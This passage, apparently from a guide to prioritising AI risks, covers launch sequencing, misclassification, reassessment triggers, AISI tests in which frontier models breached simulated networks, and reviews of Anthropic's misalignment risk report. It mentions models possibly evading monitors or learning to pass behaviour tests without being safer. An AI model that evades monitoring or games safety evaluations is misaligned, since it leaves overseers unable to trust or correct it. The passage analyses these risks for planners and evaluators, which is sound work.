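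The sequence assumes that one office launches every project and needs three months for each. The office starts on cyberattacks in December 2026, the pandemic in March 2027 and loss of control in June, just in time for all three deadlines. Fraud ranks third by priority but waits until September, because launching that project first would make the other three three months late. The fraud project would save about $12 million a month, so the nine-month delay costs roughly $105 million. A planner who could hire a second launch team for less than that should do so.

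The order at the top of the priority list could easily change. The money might remove anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of the loss-of-control risk, which would prevent between $0.4 billion and $40 billion of harm, so nobody can say whether loss of control or the pandemic should come first. If each death is instead valued at $1 million, the same spending would prevent $700 million of harm from fraud, $600 million from the pandemic and $400 million from loss of control, so fraud would come first. Job loss comes last with either value.

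### Signs of a bad classification

If nearly every risk is classed as large, the classes can't help anyone choose. For example, 18 of the 24 risks would be large if a funder used that label for any risk that the Delphi panel gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The worked example has a milder version of the same fault, with five of its six problems in the medium class. A crowded class can be accurate, because several AI risks may be that serious. The planner then has to divide the class or rank the risks within it by their estimates.

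Another bad sign is a class that changes with the wording of the risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the descriptions of their severity levels could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line, which they chose as a reference point, not an objective threshold. False information is an obvious candidate to cross it, because its estimate of 12.8 per cent has an interval of 8.9 to 18.1. A planner can test for this by giving two groups of raters the same risk in different words. One group might rate "AI-enabled fraud" and the other "criminals who use AI to steal people's savings". If the groups choose different classes, the entry needs a more exact description of who does what to whom.

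If the ratings on a list never change, the list is probably out of date. AI changed a great deal in 2026, so a planner whose ratings all stayed the same that year should ask whether anyone reviewed them. It helps to write beside each rating the evidence that would change it. If the raters can't think of any, the rating reflects their attitude towards the risk rather than an estimate of it. Ratings can also change too often. A risk that changes class after every headline was always too close to the cut-off for its label to mean much.

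The last sign is that the rater gains from the result. A developer can avoid costly safeguards if it rates its own model as low-risk. A security company may win customers by rating cyberattacks as a large risk, and a campaign group may win donors in the same way. These interests don't make a rating wrong, but someone with different interests should repeat it from the same evidence, and the planner should look hardest at any estimate that falls just on the side of a cut-off that benefits the rater.

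### When to rate a risk again

Qiao and colleagues recommend regular reassessment as AI's abilities grow and evidence accumulates. A fixed date is a good minimum, but some events should reopen a rating at once:

- A model passes a test that earlier models failed.
- Recorded incidents rise or fall by an amount set in advance.
- A forecast behind the rating turns out to be wrong.
- A dangerous ability becomes available to many more people.

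In 2026, cyber risk met all four conditions, and each called for a different change to the estimates.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first estimate implies growth of 2.8 times a year, and the second 5.9 times. A planner who had relied on the first estimate therefore had reason to reassess their rating of cyber risk before any attack occurred.

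In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to complete takeover, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. The model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The network was small and weakly defended, the model began with access to it, and nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

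That result was a reason to raise the likelihood of attacks on small businesses, but only weak evidence about power stations. The model also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version solved this simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The later result matters more for the infrastructure row in the worked example.

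Real attacks took longer to change. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws companies were finding.

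Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may refer to different measures. But if attacks were already rising at the start of September, officials took nearly three months to report the rise, and a planner who waited for their statement would have been just as late.

In its November statement, the agency also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using tools that security teams had built to test their own defences. With AI, those tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. It also thought they were noisy enough to detect easily, though later tools might be stealthier.

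Such evidence should raise the estimated likelihood of attacks, but not the estimated severity of the worst one. It also supports a high tractability figure, because people already know how to fix the weaknesses.

On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder network. It had spent five months building the network with a security company, following many of the practices that defenders recommend and leaving no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

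With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate under the same conditions is probably above about 78 per cent. April's 3 successes in 10 attempts were consistent with a rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The second network was harder, so these figures understate the improvement.

The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In separate tests by Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

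December's result removes the main reason for discounting April's, which was that the network had been weak. It doesn't show that a model can beat an alert security team. The worked example's cyber estimates start from forecasts that experts made in May and June, so they include neither this result nor the rise in attacks. A planner might now double the central likelihood to 20 per cent and the central damage to $60 billion:

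0.2 × $60 billion = $12 billion

Expected harm is four times higher, but the problem is still medium, so a planner who recorded only the labels would see no change. If $10 million still removes 5 per cent of the risk, though, the problem is now a higher priority, because that money prevents $600 million of harm, almost as much as the same money spent on fraud.

The deadline can also shift. AISI found that recent models anyone can download perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading restricted models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a similar lag would make its abilities freely available between March and June 2027, with no company able to enforce safeguards. AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps, but spring 2027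 is a plausible early date. A two-year programme to replace old systems can't finish by then, so the first few months should go to basic measures, such as installing security updates and restricting access.

### Why a low rating needs checking

People tend to examine a high rating closely, because it costs someone money. They usually stop discussing a risk once it is rated low, so an error in that rating can last for years. Reviewers need to check the reasons for a low rating as well as the rating itself.

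Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's own models as low, for several reasons. Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of the document in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with the company's conclusion but not with the reasons given for it.

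Although both organisations chose the same label, their grounds matter because they determine how long a rating lasts. A rating based on a model's limited abilities may stop holding when the company trains the next model. One based on good behaviour needs review whenever the training method changes, and one based on monitoring fails if a model learns to evade the monitor. Anthropic lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

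Losing some of its grounds also makes a rating less secure, even if it is correct. Suppose a low rating has three independent grounds, each sufficient on its own and each 80 per cent likely to be sound. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If a reviewer rejects two of them, the label stays "low", but the chance that nothing supports it rises to 20 per cent, 25 times as high.

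In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from models as of mid-July were low. But it also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A risk can be low today and still have reached the point at which a company should prepare for it to rise, so a planner should record a risk's size and its early-warning trigger separately.

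The checks also have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR had much more access to private data for the November review, but Anthropic could again redact non-public information.

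Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and has no authority that it can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that such ties would normally disqualify a financial auditor. These are good reasons not to rely on one reviewer, but METR's disagreement over the grounds shows that a reviewer without formal power can still find weaknesses.

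Independent auditors would still face the problem of measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that researchers have no settled method for telling whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models score on tests of behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer. An auditor can verify that a company ran a test without knowing whether the test measures the danger. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be open, so that outsiders can dispute what it means.

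A planner with many low and medium ratings can't send them all to outside reviewers. The best ratings to check first are those that would be most wrong if the high estimates were true. In the worked example, that is the pandemic rating. The pandemic's expected harm would rise from 60,000 deaths to 10 million under the high estimates, and its likelihood is a guess.
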